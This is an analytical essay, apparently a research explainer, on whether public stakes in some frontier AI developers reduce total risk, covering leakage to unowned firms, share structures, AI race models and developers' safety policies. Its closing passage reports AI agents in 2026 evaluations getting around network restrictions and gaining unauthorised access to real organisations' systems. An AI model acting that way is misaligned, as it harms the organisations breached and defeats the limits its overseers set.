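# Coverage gaps when a public owner controls only some frontier AI developers

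## Which AI developers a public owner would control

Public ownership of artificial intelligence (AI) companies means that a government, or a fund that holds assets for the public, owns shares in the companies that build AI systems. Some supporters want citizens to get part of the gain if AI makes its owners very rich. Others want control. A shareholder with enough votes can choose a company's directors, and through them decide how thoroughly the company tests a model before release, how well it guards the model against theft, or whether it trains the next one. This control is limited because the most capable AI comes from perhaps a dozen companies in several countries, and no government is likely to own all of them. A state could make its own companies more careful while the others carried on as before or sped up.

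Most of the real cases come from the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the top AI companies, payable in stock, while President Trump prefers voluntary deals, according to Axios (*Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*). The news outlet SAN reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has discussed giving the government 5%. Trump said "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and its rival Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

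Press reports up to late November 2026 show no public owner directing the safety conduct of a US frontier developer. The government has stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, cited in CBS News's *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. But the holdings CBS News describes are in chipmakers, mining companies, a magnet maker and a steelmaker. Trump has also talked about a stake in Nvidia, which designs the chips many developers use to train their models, but Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) mentions no decision or prior talks.

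### Coverage and leakage

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A public owner is a state, or a fund held for the public, with shares or special voting rights in companies. An owned firm is a developer whose safety conduct the public owner can direct or veto through those rights. Any other developer is an unowned firm. If a government has a tenth of a company's shares but no say in what the company does, the company counts as unowned.

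Coverage is the share of frontier development that the owned firms carry out. Leakage is the increase in risky activity at other firms caused by restraint at the owned firms. The leakage rate is that increase divided by the reduction in risky activity at the owned firms.

Suppose a country has two developers, A and B. Each year, firm A carries out six risky training runs (a training run is the long computation that produces a model) and firm B carries out four. The public owner controls only A, so coverage is 60%. The owner makes A give up four of its six runs. Some customers who want the more capable models A no longer builds move to B, which adds one run to serve them. B has replaced one of the four runs A gave up, so the leakage rate is 25%, and the national total falls from ten runs to seven. If B had added four runs, leakage would have been 100% and the total would have stayed at ten,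 with four runs moved to a firm the owner cannot direct. If B had added five, the total would have risen to eleven. There could also be a positive spillover, in which B copied A's caution and dropped one of its own runs, reducing the total to five.

The example counts every run as equally dangerous, which is probably its weakest part. Suppose leakage is 75%, so B adds three runs when A gives up four, but B takes so little care that each of its runs is twice as risky as one of A's. B's three new runs then add as much risk as six of A's, so total risk rises even though there is one fewer run. In general, total risk falls only when *k* × *L* is less than 1, where *L* is the leakage rate and *k* is the risk of an extra run outside relative to that of a run given up inside.

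### What shares allow an owner to do

Under the law of Delaware, where Intel and Anthropic are incorporated, the board of directors runs a company and appoints its executives. Shareholders elect the directors, vote on mergers and on changes to the company's charter, and can inspect certain records if they have a proper purpose. They can also put resolutions to a vote, but at American companies most resolutions about how to run the business are only advisory. A shareholder that wants a laboratory to delay a model therefore cannot order the delay itself and needs directors who will. It also needs directors for information, since the test results of an unreleased model, unlike the published accounts, may be available only to management and the board.

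With 5% of the votes, an owner can speak, make proposals and try to persuade other investors, but under ordinary voting rules it cannot elect a single director alone. Investors in private companies often negotiate a board seat or a veto as a condition of investing, so 5% with a well-drafted contract can give an owner more control than 30% without one. At exactly 50%, the owner can block anything that needs a majority, but it cannot be sure of passing its own proposals. With one more vote, it can normally elect the whole board. At a company with many small shareholders, well under half is often enough, because many of them never vote. Directors still owe duties to the company and all its shareholders, and a minority that lost money because the state ran the firm for the state's purposes might sue. At 100%, the owner has no minority shareholders to consider, and it can replace the board whenever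 it likes, rewrite the charter and ask for any company document.

A golden share lets its holder block specified decisions, whatever the size of its investment. According to SAN, the US government has one in U.S. Steel that lets it veto plant closures, among other things, without holding ordinary equity in the company. A similar right over the release of a new AI model would make its holder a public owner with real control and almost no capital at stake.

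The government's stake in Intel is the opposite case, because it involves a great deal of capital and hardly any control. In August 2025 Washington agreed to pay the chipmaker about $8.9 billion, from support it had already promised, for up to 433 million shares, nearly 10% of the company. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, the Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and any other proposal the board recommends, and against any it does not. It may vote as it wishes only on a breach of the agreement, a step that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government, or one that would impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken of non-voting shares, but these shares do carry votes. According to Intel, as reported in OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government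 $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), the government also has no board seat and no governance or information rights.

This is less neutral than the word "passive" suggests. Intel correctly warned its other shareholders that the arrangement would reduce their influence over the choice of directors, since management had gained the support of almost a tenth of the votes. If a stake in an AI laboratory carried the same clause, the government would vote with management against a pension fund that wanted the laboratory to slow down.

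One part of the Intel deal does bear on the company's conduct. The government received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which manufactures chips, drops below 51%, so selling the factories would let the government dilute the other shareholders. These warrants protect only domestic manufacturing, but in principle a government could tie similar ones to a safety commitment, so that it could buy shares at a fixed price in a laboratory that released an untested model.

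MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, has a closer tie to its public investor. The Defense Department bought $400 million of its preferred stock and received a warrant. Converting the stock and exercising the warrant would give the department 15% of the common shares, according to Benzinga's *MP Materials gets Pentagon boost as US battles China for rare earths*. MP Materials (2025) also disclosed a promised loan of $150 million, a guaranteed minimum price for ten years and a ten-year agreement under which the department buys its magnets. Because its biggest shareholder is also its lender and customer, the company has reasons besides shareholder votes to heed the department.

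A government can influence a company without owning shares in it. The US government has no equity in Nvidia, yet CBS News described the White House as instrumental in Jensen Huang's return as chief executive in November 2026. Sen reported in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?* that Huang denied Trump had pressured the board. Pressure like this could also affect safety, presumably for better or worse. Buying shares would not secure it, because it comes from the state's power as a regulator and customer and changes with whoever is in office.

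Some advocates of public stakes want them to be passive. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would put any state holding into a ring-fenced fund with capped or suspended votes, and leave safety to general laws enforced by independent regulators and courts. He reasonably worries about governments politicising models or shielding favoured firms. But a fund designed this way has zero coverage, however many companies it invests in. Kalash also acknowledges that it may weaken the regulators he relies on, since a state that part-owns a company has a reason to regulate it leniently. Axios gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion.

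### Which developers are within reach

An owner's share of the equity can also differ widely from its share of the votes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and reached a valuation of $2.01 trillion at the opening, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026). Anyone can now buy its Class A shares, but Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the offering, describes a single Class F share that belongs to a company of the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the general vote. Another special class, Class T, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elect a majority of the board. That majority is four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*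 (2026).

A government that bought every Class A share, including the founders' own, would have 49.9% of the general vote and could still be outvoted by the founders' single separate share. It could not be sure of electing any director, because the trust picks four and the founders' share decides the other three. With 5% of Class A, it would have about 2.5% of the vote. A large investment does not guarantee voting power. Amazon and Google each have a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, but both hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them.

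The founders' control over Anthropic has narrow limits. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the co-founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's, and that the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. After the founders' share has gone, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so even a buyer with most of the Class A votes would need years to replace the directors it can vote on. A public owner that wanted a say over Anthropic's safety decisions would have to win over the founders and the trustees, or get a legislature to change the rules.

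The table below applies the same test to the main groups of developers. It assumes an American public owner that relies only on its shares, with no new law. The groups overlap because a Chinese or European company may also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

| Group | Examples | Could an American public owner gain control through shares? |
|---|---|---|
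| US private laboratories | OpenAI | Only if the company agrees. There is no stock-market listing, so votes, vetoes and board seats depend on negotiation. |
| US listed groups with dominant founders | Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX | It could buy shares, but not control while the founders keep their special votes. |
| US listed groups with one vote per share | Microsoft, Amazon | Yes on paper, at an enormous price. |
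| Chinese developers | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | No. Some have shares that foreigners can buy, but Beijing would hardly let a US state investor take control. |
| European developers | Mistral AI | A minority stake at most, with the company's consent; European governments can block foreign takeovers. |
| Open-weight developers | DeepSeek, Mistral AI and others | As for the company's home country. Control would cover future releases, not copies already in circulation. |
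| Laboratories with little revenue | Safe Superintelligence | If American, yes with the founders' agreement. A scheme that selects companies by revenue could miss them. |

For comparison with the price of Microsoft or Amazon, the US government had committed about $10 billion to all its equity stakes by February 2026, most of it to Intel, according to a think-tank estimate cited by CBS News. That would not buy 1% of Anthropic at the offering price. Geography matters less than the table might suggest in one respect, because control of a parent company extends to its foreign subsidiaries. Control of Alphabet would therefore include Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

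An American public owner acting through the market would thus have almost no coverage. With a company's consent, it might gain control of one developer, most plausibly OpenAI, but only if the deal included votes or vetoes that nobody has reported so far. Legislation could cover every large American developer but would still leave out Chinese and European developers. It would also leave out the open-weight models already in circulation. These trail the best closed models, but no shareholder can recall them.

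Partial ownership is therefore the realistic case. Total risk falls if unowned firms carry on as before or copy the owned ones. If they take over the work that the owned firms gave up, the risk moves to firms where the public owner has no vote, and total risk can rise above its starting level if they do that work less carefully. The outcome depends on how easily customers, researchers and investors can leave an owned firm, and on how its rivals respond when they do.

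## How restraint at owned firms changes risk at the others

When a public owner makes its firms more careful, the risk at other firms may rise or fall in response. The leakage rate, *L*, measures that response:

*L* = (increase in risky activity at unowned firms) ÷ (reduction in risky activity at owned firms)

With positive spillover, *L* is negative. The activity could be training runs, sales or computing time, but then the danger of each unit also matters, as it did with firm B's riskier training runs. If anyone could estimate risk, *L* could be calculated from risk itself, and total risk would fall whenever *L* was below 100%.

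### How risk moves to unowned firms

The most obvious way restraint at an owned firm can change risk at its rivals is by sending them customers. Suppose the owned firm holds back a model for three extra months of testing. A software company that wants the best coding model may be able to switch to a rival by changing a few lines of code, and its payments then help finance the rival's next training run. A hospital that has spent a year fitting the owned firm's model into its record system will probably wait. This shift should therefore be largest where buyers see the models as interchangeable.

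Chips may matter more than customers in the short run, because manufacturers cannot quickly make more of them. If the owned firm cancels an order for 100,000 chips and a rival takes it over, the rival gains all the computing power the owned firm gave up, even if no customers switch. The owner could prevent this by having the firm keep the order and use the chips for safety research or for serving customers. The owner has less influence over capital, because investors who expect the firm to grow slowly can invest in a competitor instead.

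Rivals might also cut safety to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this type, in which a company moves forward each round by 1 if it develops safely and by 1.5 if it does not. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and every unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses all its earnings, including the prize.

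This evidence does not clearly predict leakage. If the owned firm was in the lead, its restraint lets the others catch up without cutting corners, so they should feel less need to cut them. The participants also reacted to their opponent's previous choices, and some might have responded to caution with caution of their own. Under the rules in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a company's recklessness endangers only its own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

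*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rivalry between states, suggests another way a leader's restraint could backfire. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. If the leader stands still, the laggard would presumably catch up and use the technology sooner.

### How caution can spread

An owned firm could publish its safety methods. If it developed a good test for whether a model hides dangerous abilities, a rival could run it for little more than the cost of the computing time. Rivals will readily adopt methods that are cheap or that also improve the product. They have much less reason to copy one that delays every release by three months, and the public owner has no vote at those firms to make them do so.

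Restraint can also reduce the pressure to race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work). If one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Public ownership might make such a commitment more believable, because managers could not drop it on their own, but rivals would know that a new government could still reverse it.

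Customers may also come to expect more of the other firms. A bank that has received detailed test reports from an owned firm may ask its other suppliers for the same. This pressure should work best for harms the buyer itself would suffer, such as leaked data or unreliable answers, because a bank has little commercial reason to pay extra for a model that is less useful to terrorists.

### Leakage in a market with four firms

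An example with invented numbers shows how much leakage ordinary competition can produce. It uses the Cournot model, in which each firm decides how much to sell and the price depends on the total. Four equal firms sell the same AI service. The price is *A* − *Q*, where *Q* is total output, and each firm's unit cost is initially *A* − 100. Each unit sold initially carries one unit of risk. A safety measure adds 10 to an owned firm's unit cost and halves the risk of each unit it sells.

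If a firm sells one more unit, it earns the price minus its unit cost, but it also pushes the price down by 1 on everything else it sells. It therefore stops expanding when its output equals its profit margin:

*q* = price − unit cost

Adding this up over *n* firms, and using the fact that *Q* is *A* minus the price, gives

price = (*A* + sum of the firms' unit costs) ÷ (*n* + 1)

With four firms and no safety measure, the price is 20 above unit cost. Each firm sells 20 units, so total output and total risk are both 80.

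Now let the public owner control *m* of the four firms. Each owned firm adds 10 to the sum of unit costs, which raises the price by 10 ÷ 5 = 2. Every unowned firm has a margin 2*m* higher than before and sells 2*m* more. An owned firm gains the same 2*m* on the price but pays 10 more per unit, so it sells 10 − 2*m* less. Dividing the total increase outside by the total reduction inside, for any number of firms, gives

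*L* = (*n* − *m*) ÷ (*n* + 1 − *m*)

The size of the extra cost cancels out, provided that the owned firms stay in the market.

| Owned firms | Sales of each owned firm | Sales of each unowned firm | Leakage in output | Total risk | Rise in risk per unit at unowned firms that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – | 80 | – |
| 1 | 12 | 22 | 75% | 72 | 12% |
| 2 | 14 | 24 | 67% | 62 | 38% |
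| 3 | 16 | 26 | 50% | 50 | 115% |
| 4 | 18 | – | 0% | 36 | – |

With one owned firm, the other three make up three quarters of its lost output, but total risk falls by a tenth, from 80 to 72. The owned firm's risk drops from 20 to 6 because it sells only 12 units, each half as dangerous as before, while risk at the other three rises by 6 in total. Most of the reduction comes from making each unit safer. If the owned firm had cut its sales to 12 units without making them safer, total risk would have fallen only to 78.

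Total risk also depends on what the safety measure costs. With one owned firm, it is 70 plus a fifth of the extra unit cost. A free measure that halved the danger would bring total risk down to 70, while one that cost 25 per unit would drive the owned firm out of the market and leave total risk at 75. An owner with low coverage therefore has a good reason to look for cheap safety measures, apart from the money it has invested.

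A small rise in danger at the unowned firms can cancel the gain from owning a single firm. The three unowned firms sell 66 units in total. If each unit becomes about 12% more dangerous, those firms contribute 74 units of risk and the owned firm contributes 6, which brings the total back to 80. With three owned firms, the last unowned one would have to become more than twice as dangerous per unit to cancel the gain.

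Real leakage could be higher or lower than these figures. If the unowned firms cannot get more chips, they cannot expand much, and leakage falls. If the firms sell identical services and compete on price, a firm with higher costs could lose nearly all its customers, and leakage would approach 100%. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* applies a similar industry-level approach to climate rules that cover only some firms, and estimates leakage of 25–30% or higher for European steel.

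### Harms that add up and harms set by the weakest link

The four-firm example assumes that every firm's risk adds to the total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the total supply of many shared goods is not the sum of what each person provides. Under his weakest-link rule, everyone gets only the smallest amount that anyone provides. If each household on an island builds its own stretch of the sea wall, the height of the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods.

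AI could cause both additive and weakest-link harms. Fraud is mostly additive, because a model that refuses to write scam messages prevents some scams even if other models still write them. Help with making a biological weapon is closer to the weakest-link case, because someone who wants that help can try every model and needs only one capable model that will give it.

Suppose that in the four-firm market the danger to society depends only on the firm with the highest risk per unit. That highest risk starts at 1, stays at 1 after the public owner has made one, two or three firms safer, and falls to one half only when the fourth is covered. Partial ownership therefore does not reduce the danger, however low the leakage rate is. If the last unowned firm responds by taking less care, society is in more danger than before.

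Most catastrophic risks probably lie in between, and where they lie depends on how likely each developer is to fail. Suppose that any of four developers could independently cause the same catastrophe. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 7.8%, and halving the risk at one developer lowers it to 6.8%. Simply adding the four risks gives nearly the same figures, 8% and 7%. If each has a 90% chance, catastrophe is nearly certain, and halving the risk at three of the four still leaves it at about 98%. Partial coverage therefore removes a much larger share of the total risk when each developer's risk is low.

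Under Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, which is the opposite of the weakest-link rule. Published safety research arguably works this way, because if one laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, the others can use it too. A public owner with a single firm might therefore achieve a great deal through research but very little by keeping that firm's most dangerous model off the market.

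### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Companies in the four-firm market sell a familiar service, and none wins outright. AI developers may instead believe that the first to build a sufficiently powerful system will gain far more than anyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between *n* teams.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When μ is high, capability mostly decides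 the race, and a team gains little by reducing safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases it has now added ε to the chance of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

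*s* = μ ÷ (*en*)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Adding teams increases the danger because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Putting μ = 2 and *e* = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

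| What the teams know | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 61% |

Knowledge makes disaster more likely because it lets the leader react to a close race. When the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second-place team. If *e* = 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

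Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team rarely beats many competitors. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

This model has no public owner, but one can easily be added roughly. If four teams know nothing about capabilities, and μ and *e* both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. If the owner then forces one team to be completely safe, that team will almost never win, so the other three race as if it were absent. Each of the three now has a better chance of winning and more to lose, so they raise their safety to about 0.33, and the chance of disaster falls to about 67%. This reduction is small compared with the effect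 of making all four teams safe.

If the owner controlled several teams, it could also stop them from racing each other. Armstrong and his co-authors thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge.

### What newer race models add

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more firms mean more danger, though for a slightly different reason. They held the industry's total resources fixed and found that splitting them among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, each one keeps racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused.

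Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the effect of one laboratory's restraint. In Gan's model, three laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. In the baseline, each spends 50% of its computing power on this research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took that probability from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and did not estimate it.

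If one laboratory cuts its capability research to 0.06% of computing power, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three had to make the same cut, the probability would fall to 6%. Restraint at one laboratory therefore achieves 27% of the reduction that a common rule would.

Most of this shortfall arises because the public owner controls only one laboratory out of three, not because of leakage. In Gan's model, each laboratory contributes an equal share of the hazard when all go at the same speed. If the two rivals had not reacted, the same formula would put the probability of catastrophe at about 61%. Their slowing down lowers that figure by only four points, so most of the danger remains even with positive spillover.

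In this model, rivals do not always slow down when one laboratory drops back. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe, but an extra month's lead may also raise their chances of winning by more than it did before. For small changes from an equal race between *N* laboratories, Gan showed that rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a laboratory would have without it. That threshold is 3 for three laboratories, 8 for four and 15 for five. A moderate restriction on one developer in a crowded industry could therefore make the others speed up.

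Gan's results also suggest that sharing safety methods may not spread caution. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept to the same speed, but they respond by racing faster, so it falls only to 66%. The same thing happens if every laboratory has to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety. They put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is still 54%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, similarly provides for safety controls and audits but leaves the companies free to choose their speed. A public owner that gave orders about testing but not speed would presumably have the same problem at its own firms.

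*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, which is less than the maximum speed of AI development, set at 1. The risk of disaster is above zero whenever either firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and zero otherwise. "Racing" means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means keeping level with safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

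What happens depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single hazard rate:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing together, because each would do better by racing.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by departing from it alone) and racing is not.
- Between the two values both are equilibria, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

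In one of their examples, *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard rate is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But if the leader paces while its rival races, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races as well. This small difference is enough to make a profit-seeking leader race. A public owner could order the leader to pace and accept the loss. That would keep the leader safe, but would not by itself make the rival stop racing.

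### Where the models disagree

In most of the models, more competitors usually make a race more dangerous. The models differ on whether one firm's caution makes its rivals more cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down in response to a believable commitment, while in Gan's model they may speed up. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest a further problem with unconditional restraint. In the middle range of danger, a firm keeps pacing partly because its rival would respond to cheating by racing. An owned firm ordered to stay slow whatever happens cannot make that threat, so its rival could race without provoking a response.

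Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more about rivals usually increases the danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The difference comes largely from timing. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to cheating, and a firm that can conceal its progress for longer has more to gain by cheating. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds two opposing effects even without responses to cheating, because states that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that the gap between them is too wide to justify competing so hard.

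Sharing research is different from revealing who is ahead. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and publishing also helps foreign rivals, which Gan's model does not include.

There is also disagreement about whether self-interest could stop a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In its model, racing improves a country's chance of winning but reduces safety, and the loser of a safe race still keeps part of the benefit. The less a country minds losing, the less reason it has to race, much as when enmity is low in Armstrong's model.

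None of these models is a reliable forecast for a public owner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, assumes two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate, and acknowledges that the real race may have many more participants. A public owner would face several unequal developers, some of them abroad. The models still give the owner reason to word an order to slow down carefully. Rivals would find an unconditional order easier to believe, but an order that applies only while they also go slowly would give them a reason to do so, provided the owner can see what they are doing and would really let its own firm speed up again.

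## Whether owned firms become safety leaders or weaker competitors

A public owner that slows its firm down also changes that firm's prospects. Coverage falls if customers and investors leave for good, but rises if buyers prefer the careful firm, in which case rivals also have a commercial reason to copy it. The firm might also prosper because the government owns part of it and favours it, which has nothing to do with safety.

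### What caution costs a firm

Suppose a model costs $6 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month after running costs, until better models replace it ten months after training ends. If the firm releases it immediately, it makes a profit of $4 billion. If the firm first spends three months on safety testing, it has only seven months of sales and makes $1 billion. The delay reduces revenue by 30% but profit by 75%, which leaves the firm less money to train its next model.

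Testing also uses chips that could have trained models or served customers. A firm that refuses some kinds of work, such as searching other people's software for weaknesses, leaves that revenue to any rival willing to do the work.

A company also has to keep paying its bills during a pause. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that is committed years ahead. They argue that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. That seems too strong for a pause of a few weeks, but it is plausible for one that lasts a whole generation of models.

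### How caution could pay

If the untested model might cause an accident that forced the firm to withdraw it on the first day, three months of testing would pay for themselves by removing a 30% chance of that accident. One month of testing would need to remove only a 10% chance. The commercial case for testing therefore depends heavily on how long it takes and on whether the firm would lose its sales after an accident.

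The firm's calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. If the accident would also do $50 billion of damage to other people, three months of testing become worthwhile for society at a 5% chance. Between 5% and 30%, the test benefits society overall but leaves the firm worse off. A public owner would have good reason to order the test in that range, but should expect it to worsen the firm's accounts.

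An owned firm could recover some of the loss if cautious buyers trust a well-tested model enough to pay more for it. An owner that does not need its money back soon could also keep paying for chips during a delay that would frighten private investors.

Not every public owner would be patient, though. Senator Sanders wants his proposed fund to make direct payments to Americans, according to *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*, a critique of government stakes by the think tank American Action Forum. If those payments depended on AI profits, voters would notice a costly pause.

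### Favouritism towards owned firms

Some senators worry that public ownership would give a firm an unfair advantage. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that the Defense Department's existing deals had made other companies feel they would never win a contract, because officials would "put their thumb on the scale" for the firm in which they had a stake. He did not point to a particular contract that officials had awarded unfairly. He was sceptical about AI stakes but open to discussing them.

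Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, feared that the government would "get stuck with one company or two companies" and then find that another had a better product. Slowing down the owned firm would make this problem worse. If the firm fell behind as a result, officials would have to choose between buying its inferior model and taking business away from the government's own investment.

The American Action Forum adds that private customers might choose a state-backed supplier for its political connections. It also expects firms to use the government's board seats to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. These are predictions, although the Defense Department is already both a shareholder in MP Materials and one of its customers.

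A government that favours its own firm when awarding contracts could repay that firm for the cost of caution and move business to a developer it controls. But favouritism would also protect a careless owned firm from losing customers. A government that wants to pay for safety would do better to fund the testing directly, or to set the same safety conditions for every bidder. A careful unowned firm could then win the contract too.

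### What developers promised about their rivals

Developers have written down how far competition might weaken their caution. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

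Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company still promises to maintain its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. But according to Williams and Freund, it will adopt stronger measures only if other companies do too or if it has a clear lead. For example, security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models is now a recommendation to the whole industry.

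Anthropic's explanation is close to the handicap argument. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

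Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version widened the exception to cover a rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who had pushed to change the policy, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone.

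OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025, when it announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership decides whether to deploy a model, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A public owner with enough directors could therefore try to stop the company from using the exception.

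That would make one firm's promise more dependable, but the public owner would have to accept the drawbacks. Other firms could still use their own exceptions, since one careless developer anywhere might be enough to justify them.

Anthropic's policy also gives an owned firm a way to raise standards elsewhere. Anthropic has committed to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and it can do so at comparable cost. An owned firm that developed an effective, inexpensive safeguard could therefore improve Anthropic's as well. The history of these frameworks suggests that inexpensive measures spread more easily. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in publishing a framework, which costs little. Anthropic later gave up the promise in its own framework that might have been the most expensive to keep.

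Williams and Freund still saw some value in that promise, arguing that an actual pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious and might have pushed others to act together. But they also thought Anthropic was probably never likely to pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back in the summer of 2026, after accidents in their own testing. Between May and July, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got around network restrictions in OpenAI's training and security evaluations. The agents broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its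 Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

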